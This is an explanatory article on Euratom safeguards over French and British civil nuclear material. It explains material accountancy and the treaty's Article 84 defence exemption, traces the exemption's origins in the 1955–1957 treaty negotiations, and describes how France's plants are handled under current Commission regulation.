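# Euratom safeguards on French and British civil nuclear material and the defence exemption

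## What nuclear safeguards check and how Euratom's powers are written

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance by which an outside body checks that nuclear material is put to the use its holder has declared. In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) sends European Commission inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna sends its own, often to the same plants. Six states, including France, signed the Euratom treaty on 25 March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' reference entry *EURATOM* (2015). The United Kingdom was a member from 1973 to 2020.

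France and Britain both made nuclear weapons while they were members of Euratom. They let its inspectors into their civil plants but kept them out of their weapons programmes. The defence exemption, a single sentence in the Euratom treaty, allows this. Its meaning depends on what inspectors count and how they count it.

### Why the same material serves a reactor and a weapon

A reactor and a bomb both run on a chain reaction, in which a splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei. Few isotopes (variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons) sustain such a reaction easily, and the relevant ones here are uranium-235, plutonium-239 and uranium-233. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. The same kind of machine can produce the roughly 3 to 5% fuel that most power stations burn or the near-90% material that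 weapon designers prefer. Enrichment is a continuous scale, on which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets the threshold for "high enriched uranium" at 20%.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope, captures a neutron and decays twice to become plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The plutonium's owner can blend it with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide fuel for a power station, or convert it to metal for a warhead.

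The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days, pure plutonium oxide or fresh mixed-oxide fuel in one to three weeks, the plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the state has rehearsed the process. The agency also sets a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The 8 kg figure applies to plutonium from power stations as well as plutonium bred for weapons, except plutonium that is 80% or more plutonium-238. Inspectors cannot tell what plutonium oxide is for by examining it, so safeguards have to start from a declaration.

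Outsiders often confuse safeguards with two other regimes that govern a nuclear site. Nuclear safety aims to prevent accidents and releases of radiation, while physical protection uses guards, fences and locks to stop thieves and saboteurs. Safeguards check the operator and, behind the operator, the state, because a plant with a perfect accident record and excellent guards could still send its plutonium to a bomb factory. The aims of safeguards and physical protection can conflict. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), the current rulebook for operators, allows a carrier to accept or hand over nuclear material only against a signed receipt that describes the load. If physical protection requires it, the carrier may replace the description with an identifier that inspectors can trace to the records at both ends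 of the journey.

### Accounting for the material

The core of safeguards is material accountancy, which resembles warehouse stock control with much stricter measurement. The operator of a new plant must send the Commission a full technical description at least 200 days before the first consignment of material arrives. For a reactor, this description, given in a questionnaire, covers the routes that fuel takes through the building, the openings in the reactor vessel and the places where inspectors could fit seals and cameras. Inspectors need to know the paths by which someone could remove material.

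The Commission uses this description to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are parts of the site for which all nuclear material entering, leaving and present can be measured. It also chooses the measurement points inside each area. After consulting the operator and the state, it specifies the areas, measurement points, seals and cameras in a decision addressed to the operator.

The operator then keeps two kinds of records. Operating records hold the raw evidence, such as tank calibrations, sample results and shipping documents. Accounting records hold every change in the stock. Under the European Commission's rules, the operator reports these changes monthly, in grams. The operator also takes a physical inventory, measuring all the material present, once every calendar year and no more than 14 months after the previous one. The resulting balance is due within 30 days.

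Inspectors check the operator's figures by comparing reports with plant records, counting and identifying items, weighing containers, taking samples for laboratory analysis and measuring radiation. Spent fuel glows blue under water, and inspectors can use a viewing device above the pool to distinguish an irradiated fuel assembly from a dummy. The IAEA lists dummies as a method of concealment, along with false records, overstated waste and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

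Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material when they are not there. A seal shows that someone has opened a container but does not prevent it, and electronic seals log each opening. If a store has stayed sealed since the last count, inspectors can largely rely on that count. If a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, they measure the material again, because neither proves that any is missing.

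Suppose that a plant making mixed-oxide fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 38 kg. The book inventory is 102 kg. At the year's end the operator measures 101.7 kg. The difference is the material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF, and the IAEA calculates it as the opening inventory plus increases minus decreases, less the closing inventory:

MUF = (100 + 40 − 38) − 101.7 = 0.3 kg

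The European Commission's report form subtracts the other way, physical inventory minus book inventory, so the same shortage appears as −0.3 kg. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention they use, because a positive number on the Commission's form is an apparent gain, not an apparent loss.

The meaning of the 0.3 kg gap depends on the form of the material. If the plant held only sealed, numbered fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, and any other figure would suggest a bookkeeping error or a missing item. A gap is normal with powder, because scales and samples have errors and some powder stays behind in pipes and filters. For a plant that makes plutonium fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 0.5% (one standard deviation) when the operator closes the balance, which is half a kilogram on roughly 100 kg. If the errors follow a bell curve, the plant would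 show a gap of at least 0.3 kg, in either direction, in over half of all years even if no material had been diverted.

The gap is therefore not evidence for or against theft, since an employee who took 300 grams without altering the records could produce exactly this result. A thief taking 300 grams a year would need about 27 years to collect 8 kg, and the running total would eventually reveal the theft because random errors partly cancel over time. After 25 years, 7.5 kg would be missing, while the random uncertainty would have grown only fivefold, to 2.5 kg. A constant bias in the instrument that weighs incoming plutonium is more troublesome, because it accumulates as fast as a theft does.

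Losses are harder to detect at large plants, such as the industrial-scale reprocessing plants that France and Britain both built. The expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, so a plant that separated 5,000 kg of plutonium a year would have a standard deviation of 50 kg, more than six significant quantities. A yearly balance could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a weapon. Large plants therefore need smaller balance areas and more frequent accounts, and their safeguards have to rely much more on cameras and continuous monitoring.

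Inspectors also need a way to compare unlike materials. Euratom and the IAEA share a unit for this, the effective kilogram:

- for plutonium, the weight in kilograms;
- for uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment;
- for uranium between 0.5% and 1%, the weight multiplied by 0.0001;
- for uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, the weight multiplied by 0.00005.

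A tonne of power-station uranium enriched to 5% counts as 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 effective kilograms, while 10 kg enriched to 90% counts as 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The smaller batch counts for more than three times as much, even though it contains only 9 kg of uranium-235 and the tonne contains 50 kg, because squaring the enrichment gives extra weight to material that needs little further work. A site that customarily holds no more than one effective kilogram has lighter duties, and exports above one effective kilogram require advance notice.

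### Articles 77 to 83

Chapter 7 of the treaty, as printed in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), sets out the legal powers behind this accounting. Under Article 77, the Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores, source materials (such as natural uranium) or special fissile materials from "their intended uses as declared by the users". Special fissile material is the treaty's term for plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The Commission must also check compliance with supply conditions and with any safeguards obligations that Euratom has accepted in agreements with other countries or international organisations. Article 77 defines diversion by reference to what the user, meaning whoever holds the material, has declared, and it does not list forbidden uses.

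Articles 78 and 79 oblige operators to declare the design of their plants and to keep and produce records. Operators also need the Commission's approval for the techniques they use to chemically process irradiated material, so far as the Commission's task requires, which gives it a say over reprocessing. Under Article 80, the Commission may order holders to deposit surplus special fissile material in a store that it can supervise. This power is limited, since the holder can have the material back at once on request.

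Article 81 governs inspections. The Commission consults a state before an inspector's first assignment there, which covers all later visits by the same inspector. Inspectors have access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with safeguarded material, to the extent that the checks require. State officials may accompany them but may not delay their work. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply for an enforcement order to the President of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. In either case, the national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors can enter. Euratom has no police force, so if the state itself refused entry, enforcement would depend on that state's willingness to obey the Court.

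Inspectors report infringements to the Commission, which may under Article 82 direct the member state to end them by a set date. If the state fails to comply, the Commission or another member state concerned can take the matter straight to the Court, without the preliminary stages of ordinary infringement proceedings. Against operators the Commission has four sanctions under Article 83, in rising order of severity:

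1. a warning;
2. loss of special benefits, for instance financial or technical help;
3. up to four months under an outside administrator or board, whom the Commission and the state appoint together;
4. removal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

The list of sanctions does not include a fine. It has nothing between measures that could have little effect on a large company and measures that could close a plant. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. The third sanction also requires the state's agreement on who takes over. Where the state owns the operator, as it did for much of the French and British nuclear industries, it therefore has a say in how its own company is punished. The Commission's later dealings with the British site at Sellafield tested how effective these powers were in practice.

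### Article 84 and the defence exemption

Article 84 has three paragraphs, and the first seems to conflict with the third. Under the first, the Commission may not discriminate in applying safeguards according to the material's intended use. Taken alone, this would put plutonium for warheads under the same accounting as plutonium for power stations. The second paragraph limits the inspectors' powers to the objectives of the chapter.

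The third paragraph, which was negotiated between 1955 and 1957, creates the exemption. Materials "intended to meet defence requirements" are exempt from safeguards only if they are also "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose" or, after such processing, are "in accordance with an operational plan, placed or stored in a military establishment".

Even if a government has earmarked a batch of plutonium for weapons from the start, nobody is processing it specially for defence while it is in spent fuel, so on the plain words the safeguards apply. The reprocessing plant separates it by the same chemistry as civil plutonium, perhaps in the same tanks, and it is difficult to call that special processing. While the plutonium is in the plant's store awaiting transfer, it is neither in process nor in a military establishment. The exemption clearly begins only when someone does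 work specific to the weapon, such as casting the metal into a component. Even then, on a literal reading, a finished component waiting at a factory outside any military establishment would come back under inspection.

The sentence also does not exempt buildings. It covers materials at certain stages, so a plant is not exempt as a whole just because it handles them. Present practice differs widely from this wording. Under the European Commission's current regulation, France can take both materials and installations out of safeguards once it has "assigned" them to defence. Assignment takes a decision on paper rather than the physical work on the material that special processing involves.

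These points are open to argument because Chapter 7 does not define "specially processed", "operational plan" or "military establishment". A government could reply that reprocessing is special whenever the customer is a weapons laboratory. That reading is possible, but it gives the word "specially" little meaning, and lawyers commonly interpret exceptions to a general rule narrowly. The Court of Justice eventually gave the military a much wider exclusion than the sentence itself provides.

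### What Euratom checks and what the IAEA checks

Under Article 77, nuclear material is diverted when its use differs from the declared use, whether or not weapons are involved. A company that declared plutonium as reactor fuel and then used it in an undeclared experiment would have diverted it, even if the experiment had nothing to do with weapons. A French state body that declared plutonium for warheads and used it to make them would not have diverted it.

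The IAEA's main task follows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire any, and accept IAEA safeguards on all material in their peaceful nuclear activities as a check on that promise. For these states, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The agency also looks for material and activities that the state has not declared. Even these states have a limited military exception. By arrangement with the IAEA, they may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine.

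The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that meet this definition are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them, and they have undertaken to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty neither forbids them to make nuclear weapons for themselves nor requires them to accept inspection. France and the United Kingdom therefore concluded agreements with the IAEA separate from the one that covers Euratom members without nuclear weapons.

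Nuclear-weapon states have not promised to forgo nuclear weapons, so inspectors there have no such promise to verify. An inspection at a French power station can establish that the civil plutonium and uranium there match the accounts and that any removals were properly notified. It cannot prove that France is not making warheads, which France may lawfully do from other stocks that no inspector sees. In these states, the IAEA therefore aims only to detect withdrawals of material from safeguards that the agreement does not permit, at the plants it has selected.

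## The 1955–1957 negotiations: how France kept its weapons programme out

The defence exemption came late in the negotiation of the Euratom treaty. For most of 1956, the proposals before the six governments (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) would either have stopped France from making nuclear weapons or put its weapons material under the same inspection as the other members' material. France avoided both, although it had not yet tested a weapon or announced that it would build one. Its partners gave way because they wanted France's agreement on other matters, above all a common market.

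### What each government wanted

In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army, partly because influential people in Paris thought it would close off the option of French nuclear weapons, according to Skogmar's *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (1999). The Paris accords of October 1954 replaced the army plan and allowed West Germany to rearm within NATO and the Western European Union, a looser body that included Britain. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on German territory. The promise did not cover manufacture abroad, and Adenauer had tied it to the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its obligations.

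France's nuclear programme was about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's. French reactors produced plutonium, but the country had no plant for enriching uranium and badly wanted one for both civil and military use. France asked Britain for the technology, but in February 1955 the British replied that the Americans objected. The following month the French national defence committee rejected the idea of a European nuclear force. It concluded that France could not carry out a full civil and military programme alone and asked the foreign minister to seek a European atomic organisation. According to Deschamps in *Euratom and France's military plans*, France hoped that if the other five countries paid for part of the civil programme, it could spend more of its own money on weapons.

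France also had a civil motive. Francis Perrin, the high commissioner for atomic energy, told the National Assembly in July 1956 that without nuclear power France would need massive and increasingly expensive fuel imports within about fifteen years. The CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European integration, reproduces his speech.

Germany was about ten years behind in nuclear development because the Allied occupation had forbidden it any significant nuclear activity. Its industrialists and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, expected more from American and British technology than from French. They regarded common ownership and central purchasing as French state planning. Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic energy, told American officials that without the British, Euratom would consist of five blind members and a half-blind one, by which he meant France. He admitted in private that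 he also wanted to keep a German weapons option open. Adenauer overruled the sceptics because he thought nuclear cooperation was crucial to relations with France. Germany's main interest, however, was the common market.

The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted above all to bind Germany to the West. He expected a joint institution with its own inspectors to help with this and to discourage new national arsenals. American officials opposed a French bomb but avoided saying so in public. Douglas Dillon, the ambassador in Paris, warned that the project would fail if the French came to believe that Washington wanted them to renounce nuclear weapons.

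### From a purely peaceful community to a moratorium

The six foreign ministers agreed at Messina in June 1955 to study both an atomic community and a common market. The first expert draft on atomic energy avoided the subject of weapons. Jean Monnet, a former president of the European Coal and Steel Community, raised it openly on 18 January 1956, when his Action Committee for the United States of Europe, a group of party and trade-union leaders, called for a community that would buy and own all nuclear fuel and allow only peaceful uses. To build a bomb, a member would have had to take material from its supranational owner in breach of the treaty. The rule would have applied to both France and Germany.

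The French defence minister objected to Monnet's plan within a week. Billotte (1956), in *Letter from Pierre Gaston Billotte to Edgar Faure (Paris, 24 January 1956)*, conceded that a decision to build weapons was not imminent, but refused to give up the choice while America, Britain and the Soviet Union kept theirs. He also argued that under the plan France would make the same renunciation as Germany and lose the advantage over Germany that the Paris accords had given it. If disarmament talks then failed and France withdrew its promise, it would have no grounds for holding Germany to the same promise.

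Guy Mollet, the Socialist who became prime minister a week later, sided with Monnet. On 31 January 1956 he renounced the French claim to develop a nuclear weapon. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, links the renunciation to fears in parts of the French government that Germany would acquire such a weapon, and quotes Mollet's remark that "Whoever owns the fuel" would be able to make nuclear weapons. His renunciation had little effect on the negotiations. When the six foreign ministers met in Brussels on 11 and 12 February, they generally agreed that not every member would give up the right to make nuclear weapons, mainly with France in mind.

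The Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, chaired the committee that was turning the Messina resolution into proposals. Its report is dated 21 April 1956 (CVCE, *The Spaak Report (21 April 1956)*). Just before publication, the delegates had removed its suggestions on military uses. Five days later, Spaak proposed his own compromise in a letter to the other foreign ministers (Spaak 1956, *Lettre de Paul-Henri Spaak aux ministres des Affaires étrangères*). All members would renounce making strategic and tactical nuclear weapons for a fixed period, unless the Council of Ministers unanimously released them. After that period, a member could make weapons only with the consent of at least two others. Euratom would supply the fuel for weapons approved in this way and would apply the same controls to it as to any other fuel.

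Deschamps's date of May 1955 for this proposal cannot be right, because Spaak's committee grew out of the Messina conference of June 1955 and his letter is dated 26 April 1956. Skogmar, who relies on Spaak's memoirs and a later history, describes a five-year ban on tests followed by a vote in Euratom, and a moratorium on strategic weapons only. In the letter, Spaak did not specify a number of years, and he included tactical weapons. Dulles had mentioned five years as an example when he discussed a moratorium with French representatives in February 1956, so the figure may have come from him.

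Spaak's compromise would eventually have allowed France to build a bomb, but the plutonium for it would have stayed in Euratom's accounts. He explained in the same letter that if some members could use material freely for military purposes, the whole control system risked becoming ineffective and therefore useless.

### The French defence ministry's terms

At Venice at the end of May 1956, the ministers adopted the Spaak report as the basis for two treaties and postponed the military question. The Germans asked for inspectors to treat military uses exactly like peaceful ones, partly on principle and partly because they feared that the French would use Euratom to study German nuclear technology while hiding their own by labelling it military.

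Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, Mollet's defence minister, had considered accepting a conditional pause in weapons manufacture until the end of 1958, but he changed his mind before the treaty conference opened. In *Note from Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury to Christian Pineau (Paris, 22 June 1956)*, he told the foreign minister that a temporary renunciation would probably become permanent. During the pause, France would have to get its uranium-235 either from the United States, which restricted its use, or from a joint European plant reserved for peaceful purposes. When the pause ended, France would have a legal right to make weapons but no unrestricted enriched uranium to make them from. He therefore asked for a right to manufacture weapons with no time limit and permission to use any ore or fuel for them, including supplies bought through Euratom.

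In July the government offered the National Assembly a milder version. France would suspend nuclear explosions for four years but could keep preparing for them, and after that it would only have to consult its partners before resuming. Ozga reports that the government also assured the Assembly that Euratom would never control more than 20% of the French nuclear programme. The Assembly voted for Euratom by 332 to 181.

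*Position de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury sur l'utilisation militaire de l'énergie nucléaire* (Revue militaire d'information, August 1956) reprinted the defence minister's statements from this debate for military officers. He had argued that the suspension need not delay the weapons programme by a minute, because plutonium production set the pace of the work anyway. He thought the greater danger was a shortage of fissile material free of restrictions on military use.

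*Lettre de Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury à Guy Mollet (Paris, 10 octobre 1956)* comes closest to the eventual defence exemption. The French delegation had proposed to keep military matters out of the treaty text entirely. Bourgès-Maunoury (1956) thought this a mistake because almost every chapter of the treaty, from fuel supply and patents to inspection and health protection, would affect a weapons programme. He argued that if the negotiators left the military clauses until later, they would have to reopen civil agreements that had been hard to reach. He wanted the general rules either to leave military work unhindered or to contain exceptions for it.

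He made a limited offer on safeguards. France would declare the quantities of fissile material it used for military purposes and any depleted material it returned to the civil economy. It would not let inspectors check how it transformed and treated the material, because that could reveal how it made its weapons.

Article 84 exempts material from safeguards at nearly the same point as the minister's offer, when it is specially processed for defence. It gives the military more than he offered, since it also covers military stores and requires no declaration of quantities for exempt material. The resemblance may explain why the exemption is one sentence about processing in the safeguards chapter, when the French delegation had first wanted to leave military matters out of the treaty, but it does not prove that the drafters worked from his letter.

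Bourgès-Maunoury also asked Mollet not to disclose when France planned to hold its first test, which he expected in late 1959 or early 1960. A four-year suspension that began when the treaty took effect in January 1958 would have lasted until 1962. The treaty as signed contains no suspension, and France exploded its first device in February 1960.

### Suez and the bargain with Adenauer

The negotiations broke down in October 1956. France wanted its partners to bring their social costs, such as those of labour protection, closer to French levels, and Germany would not accept a special position for France as a nuclear and colonial power. The Suez crisis was reaching its height at the same time. Adenauer still made his scheduled visit to Paris, and on 6 November he and Mollet agreed the outlines of a compromise, as *The Relance Européenne and the Nuclear Dimension of Franco-German Rapprochement*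 (2008) recounts.

Adenauer and Mollet traded concessions between the two treaties. Adenauer agreed to harmonise social costs in the common market. In Euratom, he accepted a purchasing monopoly for nuclear material and French research that could lead to an explosion after four years. Mollet agreed that members could buy elsewhere if Euratom could not supply enough material or charged unreasonable prices, and he promised to work to complete both treaties at the same time. He did not get European money for an enrichment plant. The United States was offering enriched uranium at low prices, which made a European plant look wasteful to everyone except the French, and France decided to build one alone.

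At this stage Adenauer had only softened the German demand for inspection of all nuclear activities. According to Deschamps, Adenauer dropped it in January 1957, when he accepted that Euratom would not supervise fissile material in facilities that served a member's national defence. The exemption in the treaty is narrower, since it does not cover whole facilities. Drafting continued after his concession. The CVCE lists a review of possible military uses that the conference secretariat prepared on 1 February.

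The result was unequal because Euratom could inspect the entire German nuclear industry but only the civil sector of the French one, and France largely decided how big that sector was. The Dutch had also objected to a separate French military programme. A decade later, in the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states raised the same complaint against the nuclear-weapon states.

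### Community ownership under Article 86

Ownership of fissile material was the last major dispute over Euratom. Monnet had wanted the Community to own the material because an owner can decide who uses it. Ozga traces the idea to American law and to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Germans offered "custody" instead, and the Spaak report suggested leases. On 20 October 1956 the foreign ministers tried to avoid the choice by giving Euratom special rights that fell short of ownership.

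Mollet told Adenauer a week after their meeting that this was not enough. In his letter, transmitted in *Telegram from Maurice Faure to Maurice Couve de Murville (13 November 1956)* (Faure, 1956), he argued that Europe would need large quantities of American fissile material and that somebody would have to check how it was used. If Euratom did not, the checks would fall either to the Americans or to the planned United Nations agency, in which the Soviet Union and Arab and Asian states would take part. Mollet thought that Europeans would find either arrangement harder and harder to accept. He added that the United States would hand the task to Euratom only if Euratom's rules matched the American and British ones, under which fissile material remained public property.

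American officials had been pressing for the same thing, and in May 1956 they made authority over fuel "as complete as if Euratom owned" it a condition of substantial cooperation. Adenauer hesitated until the heads of government met in Paris in February 1957, where he accepted common ownership in return for a clause that protected users.

Article 86 makes special fissile material the property of the Community, and Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds it an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's obligations. A power company with enriched uranium in its reactor, for example, can burn it without asking the Community's permission. The Community therefore has legal title but much less practical control than Monnet had intended.

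Article 86 also limits Community ownership to material subject to safeguards under the treaty, so the Community neither owns nor inspects plutonium that falls under the defence exemption. Without this limit, the Community would have owned the plutonium in French warheads. The limit also follows from Mollet's reasoning, since he wanted common ownership so that Euratom could take over inspection from the Americans, and this reason did not apply to material that Euratom did not inspect.

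### Why Germany accepted unequal inspection

Skogmar concludes that, in the long run, Euratom served mainly to keep Germany a non-nuclear-weapon state. There is good evidence that other governments wanted this from the start. In November 1955 British officials noted that most European countries cared about atomic cooperation chiefly because it offered some military control over Germany. In January 1956 Dulles recommended the project to President Eisenhower as a way to tie Germany more firmly to the West and to simplify control over military uses. That April, a member of the House of Commons warned that nothing would stop Germany from making nuclear weapons if its industry developed reactors outside a body such as Euratom (Hansard, 1956).

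The French defence papers fit this explanation less well. Billotte thought that a purely peaceful Euratom would weaken the restraints on Germany by putting it on the same footing as France. Bourgès-Maunoury wrote in June and October about French fuel, French secrets and French freedom of action, and did not discuss German weapons. The treaty did not settle the German question either. France, Germany and Italy held talks in 1957 and 1958 that touched on developing a nuclear force together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and broke them off. Skogmar's thesis is convincing about what Euratom did once it existed and covers much of the American motive, but it does not explain why Germany signed.

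The Suez crisis probably affected the timing. It made Mollet and Adenauer more eager to agree, and Mollet wrote to Adenauer on 13 November that their countries could not let their prosperity depend more and more on Middle Eastern oil. Bourgès-Maunoury had already demanded in June an unlimited right to make nuclear weapons, and had a test date in mind before the invasion of Egypt, although Deschamps argues that the humiliation of Suez convinced France that it needed them as soon as possible.

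The common market best explains Adenauer's concession. The exemption removed the main French objection to Euratom, but it gave Germany nothing and made inspection less attractive to Germany, which had to submit all of its own plants. The common market provided the compensation Germany needed. Spaak had told the ministers in February 1956 that parliaments would have to approve a single treaty covering the whole transition of ten or twelve years, according to CVCE's *Projet de procès-verbal de la conférence de Bruxelles (11-12 février 1956)* (1956). Ratification would therefore commit France to the full market, so Germany did not have to make a permanent nuclear concession in return for only the market's first stage. The United States had advised against linking the treaties because it thought the French parliament might reject the market, and Euratom with it. In July 1957 the parliament approved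 both at the request of Bourgès-Maunoury, by then prime minister.

European integration also made inspection easier for France to accept. A country that imported American fuel had to admit American inspectors, or perhaps later those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Euratom's inspectors would belong to an institution that France helped to run, and they would not inspect French weapons work. The United States accepted Euratom's inspectors as a substitute in its 1958–1959 agreement with Euratom. According to Skogmar, this was the only time it let recipients of its nuclear exports inspect themselves. The head of the IAEA, Sterling Cole, complained that the United States sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all.

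Fuel was a weaker inducement than it seemed in 1956. That February, Eisenhower offered 20,000 kg of uranium-235 for programmes abroad, and an American study recommended that up to half go to Euratom. Governments still expected uranium to be scarce, but new deposits soon produced a surplus, and some of the treaty's provisions on supply and ownership ceased to have practical effect. The safeguards continued to work, despite Spaak's fears, but for a narrower purpose than he had in mind.

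### Why Britain stayed out

Britain took part in the early expert talks and withdrew in November 1955. Elli, drawing on British government files in *A politically-tinted rationality*, shows that in early 1957 the country's Atomic Energy Authority cared most about protecting military work, keeping long-term supply agreements and preserving the special relationship with the United States. The Authority also believed British reactors would sell on their merits without help from a European institution.

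Ozga adds that Britain's civil and military programmes had become so intertwined that it would have struggled to separate them for inspection. British diplomats also feared that membership would oblige Britain to share patents and secrets even where these affected defence. They were still making this argument in July 1957, four months after the six had signed a treaty that included a defence exemption. The exemption covered safeguards but not patents or the supply of ore, so it did not answer every British worry. But military secrecy alone can hardly explain Britain's decision not to join, since France had faced similar problems and signed.

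National standing was part of Britain's reluctance to join. One official paper of June 1957 treated it as a drawback that membership would, for the first time, put Britain "on terms of equality with the European countries" in a joint economic organisation. The Ministry of Power disagreed with the prevailing view. It thought that Britain's lead in reactors was shrinking and that Britain should use it to bargain for good terms while it lasted. Charles de Peyer, an under-secretary there, dismissed one of the arguments against joining as the rationalisation of "some emotional prejudice".

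In July 1957, the committee deciding on British membership of Euratom mainly asked whether joining would help Britain obtain a free trade area with the six, and concluded that for the moment it would not. Britain was not trying to enter the common market, so it had no reason to make the kind of bargain Adenauer had made. It joined Euratom in 1973, when it entered the European Communities.

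## France: inspecting installations that may also serve defence

Until Britain joined in 1973, France was the only Euratom member with a nuclear weapons programme. French officials and the Commission's inspectors had to work out how to handle a plant that served both a power company and the armed forces. In 1958, France set up a committee, the Comité technique Euratom, to deal with Euratom (Mijuin, *Les équipes de recherche française dans les domaines de la radiobiologie*, 2020). The European Commission dates its first safeguards regulation to 1959.

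President de Gaulle distrusted supranational institutions, and in 1961 his government refused a second term to Étienne Hirsch, the French president of the Euratom Commission. Inspections continued despite this. Bonino and Oddou, who both work for the Comité, write in *Safeguards in France* (2019) that the Commission has applied safeguards to all French civil nuclear activities for more than sixty years. Their statement covers only what France classes as civil.

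French plants differed widely in how they served defence. Marcoule, on the lower Rhône, made the plutonium for the first French bombs and later also reprocessed fuel from power stations. Pierrelatte, further upstream, enriched uranium for warheads until 1996. La Hague, on the Channel coast, has reprocessed mainly power-station fuel since 1966. The safeguards rules on defence do not name any of these plants or require France or the Commission to publish the terms of access to a particular site. Outsiders therefore know much less about what inspectors saw at Marcoule or Pierrelatte than about the rules.

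The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) provided special procedures for installations, parts of installations and materials that might enter "the production cycle for defence needs". A British minister told parliament that Article 35 of that regulation governed "mixed facilities" and that operators reported all the safeguarded material in them (Hansard, 2004). Article 35 became Article 34 of *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) and is now Article 39 of Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974, in force since 6 July 2025.

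### How Article 39 sorts plants and material

Once France has assigned a plant or material to defence, the operator does not have to give the Commission a design declaration, accounts or reports for it. France can also assign only part of a plant, so the boundary of the exemption may run through a building.

Other plants and materials are "liable to be assigned" to defence, meaning that France might assign them but has not done so. The Commission and France agree how far the regulation applies to these and by what procedures. Their agreement must let inspectors safeguard civil material and check that it goes to its declared use, and it must also cover plants that are being dismantled. In individual cases they may let an operator show "specific records" instead of shipping documents, presumably because a shipping document could identify a weapons site as the sender or recipient.

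The regulation does not define "liable to be assigned". Most separated plutonium could in principle be used in a weapon, so the phrase could cover a great deal. In practice, its scope depends on what France proposes and what the Commission accepts.

Operators of mixed installations, which handle both civil and defence material, have firmer obligations. Some of these installations alternate between using only material that France might assign to defence and using only civil material. Their operators must declare the design to the Commission by the normal deadlines. The Commission then issues the same kind of decision on accounting and surveillance as for any civil plant.

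If a plant handles civil and defence material at the same time, its operator has the same duties, but "with exceptions for reasons of national security". The defence material may include material that France has already assigned to defence and material that it might assign. The exception probably exists because inspectors can stay away while an alternating plant works for defence, but in a shared plant they might see the defence work along with the civil work. Article 39 does not specify who decides whether a security reason is good enough.

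Ordinary accounting applies to the civil material in either kind of mixed installation. Alterations to the plant are less well covered, although new pipework installed during a defence campaign could give someone a way to remove material later. At a civil plant, the operator must declare a change in purpose or layout as soon as it decides to make one, and at least 20 days before work begins. That duty is in Article 5, which Article 39 does not guarantee for mixed installations. The Commission can restore much of the duty by listing, in its decision for the plant, the changes that need advance notice, but inspectors depend on the Commission having done so.

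### Duties that never apply in France and the changes of 2025

Three duties do not apply anywhere in France, even at plants that do no defence work. French sites do not have to send the Commission the general site description that other member states' sites must update every year. French operators do not have to give 200 days' notice before they process material previously declared as waste. They also do not have to report when conditioned waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 changes location. (Conditioned waste is waste set in a material such as glass or concrete.)

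These duties implement the additional protocol between the non-nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA, which helps the agency find undeclared activities. The site description matters most because it includes buildings without nuclear material. In Germany, inspectors can ask what an unexplained building beside a reactor is for and check the answer against an official description, but Euratom's regulation gives them no such description of a French site.

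The European Commission's *Artikel 34 VO (Euratom) 2005/302* (2005), the German text of the previous clause, has the same basic categories as the 2025 clause. The 2025 clause refers only to France, since Britain has left Euratom. It adds the guarantee that inspectors can check civil material, the requirement to cover dismantling, and the option of replacing shipping documents. It also lists storage among the activities of a shared plant, which the earlier text could have covered only under "other use".

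In its explanatory text, the European Commission described the revisions to the regulation as a whole as limited in scope. Its published list of main changes covers matters such as electronic reporting, new types of plant and lighter duties for small users, but does not mention the defence clause (European Commission, 2025). The guarantee for inspectors is still a useful addition, because the earlier clause left the extent of safeguards on material that may serve defence to be settled by agreement and did not set this minimum.

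The redrafted clause also appears to contain a numbering error. The old clause listed the confidentiality article among those that apply to civil material in mixed installations, but the new one instead lists the article that repeals the previous regulation. This should have little effect, since the confidentiality article covers all information that the Commission obtains under the regulation.

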